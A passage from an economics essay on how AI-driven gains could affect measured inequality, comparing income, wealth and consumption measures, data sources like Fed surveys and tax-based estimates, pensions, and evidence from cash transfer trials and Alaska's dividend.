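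Whether the capital share will rise that far depends on how easily capital can replace labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that it will once AI and robots can do all human work. The essay partly defends Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich accumulate capital faster than everyone else. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as capital accumulated, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%.

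They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. If the owners keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls. They think robots would be different, because a robot that needs no human operator stays useful however many others there are.

Economists often express this with a production function in which the ratio of capital income to wages is proportional to $(K/L)^\theta$, where $K/L$ is capital per worker. If $\theta$ is negative, capital and labour are complements, like hammers and hands, and more capital per worker raises the wage share. If $\theta$ is positive, they are substitutes, and more capital per worker lowers it. For example, if capital per worker increases tenfold, a capital share of one-third falls to 14% with $\theta = -0.5$ and rises to 61% with $\theta = 0.5$.

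Trammell and Patel estimate where income inequality would end up using American Gini coefficients, which are 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, a capital share of 100% would push the income Gini to about 0.75. But poorer people's wealth is largely housing, and AI makes companies more productive but not a cheap house in Kansas City. Company shares are also distributed less equally than wealth overall. The Gini for public stock is well over 0.9, and about 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of what the income Gini might reach. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The American Gini could then keep rising if the rich saved more than other people and earned better returns, partly because so much of the growth is in private companies that ordinary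 savers cannot buy into.

Trammell and Patel cite contrary evidence from a review of 2,419 estimates in 77 studies, which found that capital in the US economy is not highly substitutable for labour. They answer that these studies describe machines that needed people, and that full automation would remove the need. That is reasonable, but it makes their conclusion depend on automation being full. If people kept spending 30% of their income on human nurses, teachers and musicians because they preferred humans, the capital share could not rise above 70%, nor the income Gini in the five-household country above 0.58. Growiec and colleagues include a similar scenario, in which AI remains a tool that makes human work more valuable and the capital share settles below 100%.

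A critic can also accept full automation and still expect diminishing returns. Ten times as many data centres would need far more land and electricity, and each would earn less if these were scarce. But the lost income would go to landowners and power companies, not to workers, so the income Gini would depend on who owned the land. The average American does not own the Montana pasture that Trammell and Patel mention as a possible site for solar farms.

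Diminishing returns could matter more for which companies get rich. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become abundant, and income to go to whatever is still scarce, mainly computing hardware and robots. A pledge that bound only AI model developers could then miss most of the gains.

### Smaller wage gaps and larger fortunes

Well before full automation, wages and wealth could move in opposite directions. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), modelled this for the United Kingdom. It used a survey of 28,588 workers and sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in highly exposed jobs, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation, by contrast, mostly affected routine work. The better-paid workers also had the most wealth, and held more of it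 in shares and other assets with high returns.

In the main model, AI does tasks that people used to do, which lowers the wages of the people it displaces. It also increases the return on capital and makes the economy more productive, which raises wages generally.

| Change in the Gini, in points on a scale of 0 to 100 | Wages | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier routine automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |

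The predicted fall in wage inequality is less robust than the predicted rise in wealth inequality. When Rockall and colleagues let AI make highly paid professionals more productive as well as replace some of their work, the professionals lose less, low-paid workers gain less or even lose, and wage inequality falls by less, if at all. Wealth inequality still rises markedly. The model also assumes that 30% of working hours are exposed to AI, the same share as for earlier automation, and that figure now looks low.

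Total income inequality can rise even if the wage result is correct. In the five-household country, a fall of 1.73 points in the Gini for wages would lower the Gini for total income by about 1.3 points. A rise in the capital share from 25% to just over 28% would cancel that reduction. A politician who looked only at wages would see the gap between lawyers and cleaners closing and might think AI was making the country more equal.

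Rockall and colleagues also modeled a 15% tax on capital in a version where firms choose how much AI to adopt. After the government paid out the proceeds, the tax lowered the Gini for wages by 3.4 points and for wealth by 3.7, but it cut output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. The output loss is very large for a 15% tax and depends on how sharply firms in the model cut back on AI, so the result is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

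### Income as the target

Income's main advantage is that governments already know how to use it. Employers, banks and benefit offices tell the IRS what they have paid people, so officials can check a claim without visiting homes or valuing possessions. A rule for who receives benefits could use the same income thresholds as existing tax credits. The Census Bureau publishes household income figures each September for the previous year, which is soon enough for an annual review of who needs help.

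Estimates of the top 1%'s share take much longer to settle. Piketty and colleagues were still discussing the 2019 share in a 2026 comment. A trigger that started payments when the top 1% received 15% of pre-tax income would have applied in 2019 by their figures but not by Auten and Splinter's. Naming one series in the contract would only partly solve the problem, because researchers revise their methods. Auten and Splinter note that one revision lowered Piketty and colleagues' recent top shares by about a percentage point.

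AI investment could make the problem worse. If partnerships own data centres and write off the cost of the expensive equipment early, their owners will report large losses while earning large profits. Someone will then have to guess who earned those profits, as with the pipelines.

Income for a single year is also a poor guide to who is rich. Auten and Splinter report that only about 40% of the households in the top 1% in a given year stayed there for the next three years. An engineer who sells ten years' worth of shares after a stock market listing will appear among the very rich for one year, while a founder who sells nothing may never appear there. If that founder had a salary of $1 and no dividends, he would qualify for a payment meant for households with incomes below $40,000.

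Counting unrealised gains, as the Haig–Simons definition does, would fix this, but the figures would then follow the stock market. In the five-household country, household E had a Haig–Simons income of 180 in a year when its AI shares rose by 10%. If the shares had fallen by 10% instead, E would have lost 80 on them and its income would have been 20, the same as household B's. The country's income Gini would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.23, well below any row of the table above, even though E would still have owned 79% of the wealth.

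## Wealth inequality

An AI founder who owns $20 billion of shares but earns and spends little counts as rich only when measured by wealth. The richest 1% of American households now own 32.5% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, while the poorer half own 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

### What the figures leave out

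To measure a household's wealth, or net worth, statisticians usually add up its houses, bank deposits, bonds, shares, private businesses and retirement accounts, then subtract mortgages, student loans and other debts. The list of assets varies slightly between studies. Smith, Zidar and Zwick, in *Top Wealth in America*, omit cars, jewellery and art, for example, because these produce no income that would appear on a tax return.

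Nearly every estimate of household wealth leaves out promised state pensions. A 67-year-old who expects $24,000 a year from Social Security, the American public pension, would have to pay an insurance company several hundred thousand dollars for the same income. Household wealth also excludes public assets. Norway's public fund owns about $2 trillion of shares, bonds and property, more than $350,000 per Norwegian.

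Measures of wealth also leave out future earnings, but they subtract the debts that people take on to obtain them. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth because they have borrowed against future wages. By this measure, a newly qualified doctor who owes $200,000 is poorer than a homeless person who owes nothing.

### Surveys, quarterly accounts and rich lists

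The Federal Reserve measures what people own in the most direct way, by asking them. It has run its Survey of Consumer Finances every three years since 1989. Interviewers questioned 4,367 families in 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026), a blog post on the results. Half of all families had less than about $216,000 in wealth, and a tenth had less than $210. A family needed $16.3 million to be in the top 1%, according to the Urban Institute's *Nine Charts About Wealth Inequality in America* (2026).

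The survey excludes people on the Forbes 400 list to protect their privacy. Its small sample also makes modest changes hard to detect. Median wealth rose by $4,800 between 2022 and 2025, but Bureaucracy Times calculates from the published margins of error that the change has a standard error of about $10,400, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) describes wealth inequality as "little changed," though it mentions a growing group of families under financial stress. Its tables show that the median wealth of the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 to $1,700, while the median for the tenth of families with the highest usual income rose by 31%. A loss of $2,100 matters a lot to a family that has $3,800, but it is tiny beside the country's total wealth, so it would not noticeably change the Gini coefficient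 or a top share.

The survey provides figures only every three years, while stock prices change daily, so the Federal Reserve also publishes the Distributional Financial Accounts each quarter. According to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*, staff take each group's share of each kind of asset from the survey, interpolate the shares for quarters between surveys, project them forward after the latest survey, and apply them to the national totals. For example, if they estimate that the top 0.1% hold 25% of stocks and the total value of stocks rises by $10 trillion, they add $2.5 trillion to that group's wealth.

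These accounts cannot show who owns AI companies. Eric Zwick, who co-wrote *Top Wealth in America*, points out that they assume every group holds the same mix of stocks (Osmonbekov 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). If AI stocks doubled and all other stocks stayed flat, the accounts would attribute part of the gain to a retired teacher whose only stock is in an oil company.

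American household wealth rose by a record $12.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, of which $10.7 trillion came from shares, according to Megaw (2026), in *Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains*. Osmonbekov puts the holdings of the top 0.1%, about 137,000 households, at nearly $28 trillion, or 15% of the total. Their share rose by half a percentage point in those three months, compared with 0.4 points in all of 2024, from 13.6% to 14.0%, in FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*, which comes from the same accounts. The 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances came out only in October 2026, so these figures almost certainly rest on projections from the 2022 survey, and the Federal Reserve may revise them.

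Rich lists fill the gap in data on the very top. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a company listed in America must disclose the stake to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and *Forbes* multiplies those stakes by the share price. For private companies, its journalists rely on incomplete sources such as court records and bond documents. They can also miss debts, since people don't have to disclose personal loans. Even so, the Federal Reserve uses the list in its quarterly accounts.

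### Working backwards from tax returns

Tax returns cover far more people than any survey, but they record income instead of wealth. Economists can estimate one from the other by dividing the income from an asset by the return they think the asset earns:

wealth = income ÷ rate of return

The capitalisation method estimates wealth by dividing the income reported on a tax return by an assumed rate of return. Someone who reports $1 million of interest owns $20 million of bonds if the bonds pay 5%, and $50 million if they pay 2%. The tax return doesn't show the rate, and an error of one percentage point distorts the estimate more when rates are low. Assuming 6% when the true rate is 5% makes a $20 million fortune look like $16.7 million, while assuming 2% when the true rate is 1% makes a $100 million fortune look like $50 million.

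Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman used the method to estimate American wealth inequality back to 1913. According to Equitable Growth's *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy*, they assumed that rich and poor households earn similar returns. Smith, Zidar and Zwick disputed this. They linked 3.2 billion records of interest payments between 2001 and 2016 to the people who received them, and found that ordinary savers got most of their interest from banks, while the richest got most of theirs from private investment partnerships, some of which lend to struggling companies at high rates. In 2016 the top 0.01% earned about 3.8% on their interest-bearing assets, and the bottom 99.9% earned nearly 1%. So $1 million of interest on a very rich person's tax return implied about $26 million of assets, compared with roughly $100 million at the ordinary saver's rate.

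Saez and Zucman largely accepted the point, and their revised series of 2020 gives the rich higher returns. The two sides' estimates of wealth shares for 2016 are now close:

| Group | Smith and colleagues | Saez and Zucman | Rise since 1989, in points: Smith and colleagues | Rise since 1989, in points: Saez and Zucman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 33.7% | 36.3% | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 15.7% | 18.4% | 4.6 | 6.3 |
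| Top 0.01% | 7.1% | 9.3% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Top 0.001% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Most of the remaining gap between the two estimates is in the top 0.01%. The top 1% excluding the top 0.1% holds 18.0% of wealth by one estimate and 17.9% by the other. The disagreement used to look much bigger. In their 2020 draft, Smith and colleagues put the top 0.1% share at 14% and described the rise since 1978 as half as large as earlier estimates. They put the share at 15.0% in their 2021 draft.

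Saez and Zucman (2022) replied to the final version in a paper also called *Top Wealth in America*. Their best argument is that dividends are as poor a guide to founders' wealth as to their income. To estimate shareholdings for 2016, Smith and colleagues multiply a person's dividends by about 33 and realised capital gains by about 3.7, then add the two. Facebook paid no dividend that year and Mark Zuckerberg sold about $320 million of shares, so the formula values his stake at $1.2 billion. Public filings put it at $53.4 billion. The formula values Warren Buffett's $72.1 billion stake in Berkshire Hathaway at zero. Across the Forbes 400, it accounts for $406 billion of the $865 billion in large stakes held by people on the list.

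Saez and Zucman are right here, because a filing that lists how many shares someone owns is better evidence than a guess based on dividends. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the method "may miss some of the richest Americans", and they published a supplementary estimate that uses the Forbes list. This estimate adds 0.9 points to the share of the top 0.001%, which closes the gap.

The argument about interest is harder to settle. Saez and Zucman object that the high-yielding partnerships account for only about 5% of the interest that households receive through partnerships. They calculate that American hedge funds, which have about ten times the assets, earned around 2% in 2016 instead of 6%. That figure is also an estimate, because they applied market yields to broad categories of holdings. They also argue that Smith and colleagues undervalue companies that rich people own through chains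 of partnerships, because the holding partnership's tax return omits the underlying company's sales. They are probably right, although the size of the correction is uncertain.

The two sides here agree on much more than the two sides in the income dispute. Both find that the top 1% own about a third of American wealth and that their share has risen by 7 or 8 percentage points since 1989. More recent work by Saez and Zucman points to another sharp rise at the very top. The American Prospect reports that in 2021 they expected Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed wealth tax to raise $3 trillion over ten years, and that they now expect $6.2 trillion from a similar bill. The magazine infers that top fortunes have more than doubled. That doesn't quite follow, because the tax applies only above a threshold, so the taxable part of a fortune grows faster than the fortune itself.

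### How much is a private AI company worth?

Listed shares have a market price throughout the trading day, but shares in a private company have one only when somebody buys some, which may happen once a year or less. Saez and Zucman show how much estimates of a private company's value can vary, using Koch Industries, Cargill and Dell, the three largest private companies in their comparison for 2016. The Federal Reserve's method, which multiplies a company's revenue by the price-to-revenue ratio of similar listed companies, values the three at $289 billion in total. An estimate based on their dividends gives $31 billion.

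AI start-ups are even harder to value, because they usually pay no dividend and their value depends on revenue they do not have yet. Suppose a start-up has $1 billion of revenue, comparable listed companies trade at eight times revenue, and investors valued the start-up at $60 billion in its last funding round. It is worth nothing by the dividend method, $8 billion by the Federal Reserve's method and $60 billion by the newspapers' method.

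The newspaper figure can overstate founders' wealth. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, which investors valued at $400 each last year. It now sells 5 million new shares at $1,000 each, raising $5 billion, and the press reports a valuation of $105 billion. The founders and early investors are $60 billion richer on paper, although nobody has offered to buy their shares at the new price. The new investors may also have bought a class of shares whose holders are repaid first if the company fails, in which case the founders' ordinary shares would be worth less than $1,000.

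A single large funding round can raise the richest households' share of national wealth. If the top 0.1% own nearly $28 trillion and that is 15% of the total, American households own about $186 trillion. If a round added $1 trillion to an AI company's value, and the top 0.1% owned two-thirds of the company while other American households owned the rest, the top 0.1%'s share of national wealth would rise from 15.0% to about 15.3%. That is more than half of the increase in the record second quarter of 2026. The effect would be smaller if foreign investors owned a large part of the company, since their gains are not American household wealth.

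A stock market listing can have a similar effect. When SpaceX, which owns xAI, began trading in June 2026, Elon Musk became the first trillionaire, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). The listing gave the company a daily price instead of an occasional one, but did not change its rockets or data centres.

More of American business is now private and hard to value. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms hold 19% of corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Households also held a record 33% of their wealth in shares at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. A fall in the stock market would therefore quickly cut the top share of wealth without giving poorer households anything.

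### Social Security and the Nordic countries

Whether to count public pensions as wealth affects nearly everybody, while the dispute over returns concerns a few thousand families. In *Social Security Wealth, Inequality, and Life-Cycle Saving* (2020), John Sabelhaus and Alice Volz define a person's Social Security wealth as the present value of future benefits minus the present value of the taxes the person still has to pay. It is usually low or negative for someone starting work and highest around retirement. It matters most to low earners, because they receive more in benefits relative to the taxes they paid.

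In the five-household country, household E owns $800,000 of the $1 million in private wealth. If each household also has a state pension worth $200,000, E's share of all wealth drops from 80% to 50%, and the Gini falls from 0.70 to 0.35.

Counting pensions can also change the trend. Suppose that over thirty years E's private wealth grows from 800 to 1,200, the other households' private wealth stays the same, and each pension grows from 200 to 300. E's share of private wealth rises from 80% to 85.7%, but its share of wealth including pensions rises only from 50% to 51.7%.

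In *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, Sylvain Catherine, Max Miller and Natasha Sarin concluded that top wealth shares in the United States had not changed much in three decades once they counted Social Security. Smith and colleagues leave Social Security out of their main series but agree that including it and other unfunded pension promises would flatten the trend.

Part of the flattening comes from falling interest rates. A pension of $20,000 a year for 20 years has a present value of about $249,000 at an interest rate of 5% and $327,000 at 2%. The fall in rates therefore raised pensioners' measured wealth without raising their payments. Lower rates also raise the price of bonds and shares, and since estimates of the wealth of the rich include those gains, the gains in pension wealth should be counted too.

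A better reason to keep Social Security separate is that a pensioner cannot sell it, borrow against it or leave it to a child (apart from limited survivor benefits), and Congress can cut it. Most of its funding comes from a tax on wages. If AI moves a large part of national income from wages to profits, shareholders will gain, but that tax will raise less, and the promised benefits will be worth less unless Congress finds the money elsewhere.

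Measures of private wealth can mislead, as the Nordic countries show. Sweden has one of the more equal distributions of income in the world, with a Gini for disposable income of about 0.3, but many estimates put its Gini for wealth at about 0.8 or more, roughly as high as America's. The most likely explanation is that Swedes on ordinary incomes have less need to save, because the state pays for most of their healthcare and university education, supports them if they lose their jobs, and gives them a pension. David Domeij and Paul Klein tested the role of pensions in *Public Pensions* (2002), using a model of Swedish households, and could not reproduce the country's wealth distribution without its redistributive public pension.

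A state pension can raise measured wealth inequality even when people retire on the same money. Suppose a town has nine cleaners and a factory owner with $10 million. With no state pension, each cleaner saves $400,000 by retirement, and the owner has 74% of the town's private wealth. If the state instead takes the same amount in tax over the cleaners' working lives and pays them a pension worth $400,000, they save nothing and the owner has 100% of the private wealth.

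This is a strong reason not to judge success by private wealth. A commitment that guaranteed everyone a generous income for life would give people less reason to save, so it might raise measured wealth inequality precisely because it worked. Adding the value of the guarantee to each household's wealth would correct most of the error. In the town, the owner's share would then be 74% either way.

But the Nordic case does not show that ownership is unimportant. A cleaner with a good pension gets nothing extra when a factory's profits double. Social insurance can explain why Swedish cleaners own little, but not why the rich have pulled further ahead. Smith and colleagues cite research by Bach, Calvet and Sodini, who found that differences in returns explain most of the historical rise in Sweden's top wealth shares.

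### What wealth is good for

The economist James Meade set out much of the case for spreading wealth in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He worried that automation would reduce workers' share of output and leave most income with a few owners. He did not think high wages or welfare payments would be enough, because property also gives people security, independence and bargaining strength, so he wanted many more people to own it. Wealth can also buy political influence, but Meade's argument does not depend on that.

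Two people make good test cases. A 30-year-old lawyer earns $220,000 a year, has $30,000 in the bank and owes $180,000 in student loans. Her wealth is −$150,000, which puts her near the bottom of the distribution. A 78-year-old pensioner owns a $400,000 house outright, has $5,000 in the bank and gets $24,000 a year from Social Security. His wealth is $405,000, nearly twice the median.

The top two-fifths of families by income hold 55% of American student debt, according to Bureaucracy Times. Families headed by someone aged 75 or over are the wealthiest age group in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey (ABC News, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026).

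Savings protect people when their income stops. Median wealth among the poorest quarter of families is $1,700, which would cover a little over two weeks of spending for a household in the lowest fifth by income. Only 63% of adults could pay an unexpected $400 bill with cash or its equivalent, according to Native Finance's *Fed Survey Finds Americans Still Feel Financially Stable Despite Inflation Pressures* (2026). In the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, 19.6% of families had fallen behind on a loan payment in the past year, up from 12.2% in 2022.

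The argument is strong for these families, but it is about money that people can get at quickly, and net worth can be a poor guide to that. The lawyer could live on her $30,000 for several months, while the pensioner could not pay for a $20,000 roof repair without borrowing against his house. His security comes mostly from his pension. The Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses* reports that 17% of retirees have incomes that vary from month to month, compared with 34% of other adults, and gives Social Security as one reason. A reliable income can therefore provide much of the security that Meade wanted people to get from property.

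**Freedom to refuse bad work.** Someone with a year's expenses in the bank can leave an abusive boss, wait for a better offer or retrain. Negative wealth can take away some of that freedom, so the measure is partly right about the lawyer. At 7% interest over ten years, her loans cost about $2,090 a month, so she can't easily leave the law for a job at a charity. She can probably move to another firm, though, while a warehouse worker with no debts might find it harder to change employers. The pensioner doesn't need a job, but that's because he has Social Security, not because he owns a house.

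A guaranteed income would also help people turn down bad jobs. The philosopher Karl Widerquist defends basic income largely on this ground in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), arguing that people are free only if they have the power to refuse to work for others. So this premise doesn't favor wealth over income, except that a government can cancel next year's payments more easily than it can take back shares it has already handed out.

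Unlike a salary, wealth can be inherited. The Urban Institute finds that the average white family has $1.7 million in wealth, seven times the average Black family's $242,500. White men in their early sixties have earned about 1.6 times as much over their careers as Black men of the same age. The two ratios measure different things, but the wealth ratio is much larger, and the Urban Institute lists smaller inheritances as one cause of the wealth gap.

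The pensioner's house will probably go to his children, so here his wealth matters in the way the premise supposes. Negative wealth, however, mostly doesn't pass to the next generation. If the lawyer died tomorrow, she would leave her children nothing, but if her loans are federal, the government would cancel them, so her children wouldn't start out $150,000 in debt.

Inheritance doesn't always make wealth more unequal. Mikael Elinder, Oscar Erixson and Daniel Waldenström studied Swedish population registers in *Inheritance and Wealth Inequality* (2018) and found that inheritances reduced relative wealth inequality. Richer heirs received more money, but poorer heirs received more relative to what they already had. The effect shrank because poorer heirs also spent more of their inheritance. Small inheritances can reduce relative inequality because they are common, but if the gains from AI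 went into a few enormous estates, most people would inherit nothing from them.

Trammell and Patel think that inheritance could matter much more after full automation. Today, new founders regularly overtake old fortunes, which stops the richest families from keeping everything. Once AI systems can found and run companies themselves, their owners will own the new companies too. Unless taxes or philanthropy prevent this, nearly everything would then end up with the heirs of those who were rich at the time, especially those who saved the most.

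The argument for targeting wealth inequality that is most specific to AI is that wealth gives its owners a claim on future AI income. As capital's share of income rises, people who own no capital fall behind, even if they are comfortable today. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, makes the general point in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) that wealth compounds when owners reinvest their returns, so it can grow much faster than the wealth of people who live on wages.

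In ordinary times, the wealth measure badly understates how well off the lawyer is. If her training adds $100,000 a year to her pay for 30 years, it is worth about $1.5 million at an interest rate of 5%, ten times her net debt. But if AI can do her work after five years and the extra pay stops, her training is worth only about $430,000, and she still has to repay the loans. The more likely someone thinks AI is to replace professionals, the smaller the error from leaving future earnings out of wealth.

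A pensioner with a valuable house looks rich, but the house gives him almost no stake in AI. The same is true of many families with modest wealth, since about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property. By contrast, more than half of the assets of the top 0.1% are in stocks and mutual funds. If the aim is to give people a claim on AI profits, total net worth is too broad a measure, and it would be better to use the amount of company stock each household owns, directly or through a pension. Smith and colleagues attribute 63% of the wealth of the bottom 90% to pensions, and many of those pensions hold shares in the big listed technology companies. So ordinary workers have a larger stake in AI than the shares in their brokerage accounts, though it is still small.

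The value of that claim depends on who captures the gains. Barr describes a future in which competition turns AI into a cheap commodity, in which case most of the benefit would go to users, including the pensioner. He also describes a future in which a few firms use AI to improve their own AI and pull away from everyone else. Owning shares matters far more in the second case, but the most important shares may be in companies that are still private. SpaceX's listing has let ordinary savers buy into xAI, but only after its early investors had made large gains.

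## What cash, shares and public funds do to each measure

Suppose household E, which owns 800 of the five-household country's 1,000 in wealth, gives up AI shares worth 100 that pay a dividend of 5 a year. A foundation could keep the shares and pay each household 1 a year. Or each household, including E, could receive shares worth 20 that it can never sell, and collect a dividend of 1 a year. Or the state could hold the shares in a public fund and pay everyone 1 a year, much as Alaska does with its oil money. For simplicity, assume that the four poorer households spend the extra 1 and that E goes on consuming 56.

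Under all three arrangements E loses 5 of income and gets 1 back, so incomes become 11, 21, 31, 41 and 96. The gaps between the ten pairs of households add up to 380, down from 400. Average income is still 40, so the Gini is 760 / 2,000 = 0.38. Consumption becomes 11, 21, 29, 37 and 56. Its gaps add up to 212 and its average is 30.8, so its Gini is 424 / 1,540, or about 0.28.

Only the wealth figures depend on who holds the shares. The households own 0, 10, 40, 150 and 700 if a foundation or a public fund holds the shares, and 20, 30, 60, 170 and 720 if they hold the shares themselves.

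| Measure | Before | Foundation or public fund | Share grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income Gini | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Consumption Gini | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Wealth Gini | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| E's share of household wealth | 80% | 78% | 72% |

The wealth gaps between households are the same in the last two columns and add up to 3,080, but average wealth differs. Under share grants it stays at 200, so the Gini is 6,160 / 10,000 = 0.62. With a foundation or a public fund it falls to 180, because the 100 of shares no longer belongs to any household, and the Gini is 6,160 / 9,000 = 0.68. If statisticians credited each household with a fifth of the public fund, the Gini with the fund would also be 0.62. That seems fair if the law guarantees everyone an equal dividend, but it is harder to justify for a foundation whose board could decide next year to pay for medical research instead.

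The effect of a single gift also fades quickly. E now has an income of 96 and still consumes 56, so it saves 40 a year. It will own 800 again in two and a half years if a foundation or fund holds the shares, or in two years if E kept its own 20.

The example assumes that E gets nothing back. *A Piece of the Machine*, an essay by the British MP Liam Byrne (2026), proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help private companies. Suppose E hands over the 100 of shares in return for a faster electricity grid connection that is worth 100 and earns 5 a year. E still has 800, so the wealth Gini stays at 0.70, and the income Gini falls only to 0.39. The four poorer households get their 1 a year whether or not E gets something back.

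The foundation's dividend could change how people save. With a reliable payment coming in, B and C might feel safe enough to spend some of their emergency savings. If B spends 5 and C spends 10, they own 5 and 30, and the wealth Gini returns to 0.70, although neither is worse off. The consumption Gini falls to 0.24 in the year they spend the money. A commission that judged the scheme by consumption would call it a great success, while one that judged it by private wealth would say it had done nothing. A similar effect may explain why Swedes on ordinary incomes own so little.

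### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Good evidence on what poor Americans do with regular cash comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. Two partner organisations in Illinois and Texas enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household incomes were no more than three times the federal poverty line. They picked 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The payments ran from November 2020 to October 2023, and everyone knew when they would end. At the start, participants' median net worth was about zero, and the median household had about $800 in financial assets.

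Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) combined surveys with credit records in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*. Each year, at least 93% of participants answered the surveys.

| Outcome | Effect of the extra $950 a month |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded spending | About $310 a month higher |
| Household earnings | About $210 a month lower |
| Financial assets | $1,000 to $2,300 higher |
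| Debt | About $1,800 higher |
| Net worth | About $1,000 lower |

Over the three years, each recipient got $34,200 more than a member of the control group. The estimates for debt and net worth are noisy, but Bartik and colleagues can rule out a gain in net worth of more than about $5,700, a sixth of the extra money.

Nearly half of the money is missing from the table. Bartik and colleagues think most of it went on spending that people forgot to report, which is plausible given how much American households leave out of the official survey. On that basis they estimate that recipients spent 65 to 81 cents of each dollar. The largest increases were in food, rent and transport. Spending also became steadier from month to month, which a Gini for annual consumption or wealth would not show.

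Recipients saved for a while. Their net worth was about $1,000 above the control group's in the second year, but about $2,800 below it in the third. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients' highest bank balance was on average $2,369 (35%) higher than the control group's. One recipient, Kendra, built up about $10,000 at one point and spent nearly $7,000 on a lawyer in a long court case over child support, which she won. She would fail a success test based on wealth, though she told the researchers that she didn't regard the spent savings as a missed opportunity.

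A permanent dividend might not build more wealth than temporary payments do. Bartik and colleagues suggest that policymakers who want to increase wealth should consider longer-lasting payments or some other policy. But in the textbook account of saving, people save more of a temporary windfall than of an income they expect to last, because they have to prepare for when the money stops. If recipients with three years' warning saved so little, a lifelong dividend could easily leave people with less wealth.

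*Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2024) studied another American trial, in Compton, California, where 695 low-income households received about $500 a month for two years and 1,402 did not. According to the Jain Family Institute's summary, after 18 months recipients earned less and spent less, and there were signs that they were paying down debt. Paying off debt raises net worth without raising consumption, the reverse of what happened in Illinois and Texas. I put more weight on the OpenResearch result, because Balakrishnan and colleagues surveyed only 1,074 people, about half the number of households in the trial. But these two studies are not enough to safely predict which measure a cash dividend will change most.

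### Four decades of dividends in Alaska

Each year since 1982, Alaska has paid an equal dividend to nearly every resident, including children. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue in shares, bonds and property. Until 2017 the payment ranged from about $300 to $2,100 a person.

*A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) uses census records from 1990 onwards to compare Alaskans' incomes with and without the dividend. Official statistics miss much of the money paid to children, so the paper adds it back. The dividend cut the number of people below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. It reduced the poverty rate among rural Indigenous Alaskans from 28% to less than 22%, but lowered the income Gini by only 0.02.

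Both results can be true because they describe different parts of the distribution. In 2010 the dividend was $1,281, so a family of four received $5,124, nearly a quarter of the American poverty threshold for a family of that size. This was enough to lift many families above the threshold, but it barely changed the gap between them and a surgeon who received the same cheque. The five-household country's Gini also fell by 0.02, although household A's income rose by 10%. Judging Alaska's dividend by the Gini alone would greatly understate how much it helped poor families.

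Berman measures the direct effect of the money, so his estimate would be too high if the dividend led many poorer people to stop working, but it probably didn't. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it. They found no effect on employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They think local spending of the dividends created jobs, which offset any fall in people's willingness to work. A trial that pays 1,000 people scattered over two states can't produce that effect, which may be one reason OpenResearch's recipients worked less.

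By contrast, one study found that the dividend made income inequality worse. *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (Guettabi, 2019), a research review, describes this study by Kozminski and Baek, who analysed how the dividend and inequality moved over time. They suggest that poorer Alaskans spend the money while richer ones invest it and earn a return. The mechanism is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The size of the dividend depends on the fund's investment income over five years, so it tends to be large after good years in the markets, when rich Alaskans' own investments have also done well. Inequality and the dividend could therefore rise together without either causing the other.

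Guettabi objects that the proposed mechanism conflicts with the spending data. In *Explaining Consumption Excess Sensitivity with Near-Rationality*, Kueng (2015) used records from a personal finance website and found that Alaskans spent about 30 cents of each dividend dollar on services and goods such as food soon after it arrived. Richer households spent a larger share. In the later version that Guettabi cites, the top fifth by income spent about 70 cents of each dollar and the bottom fifth about 10.

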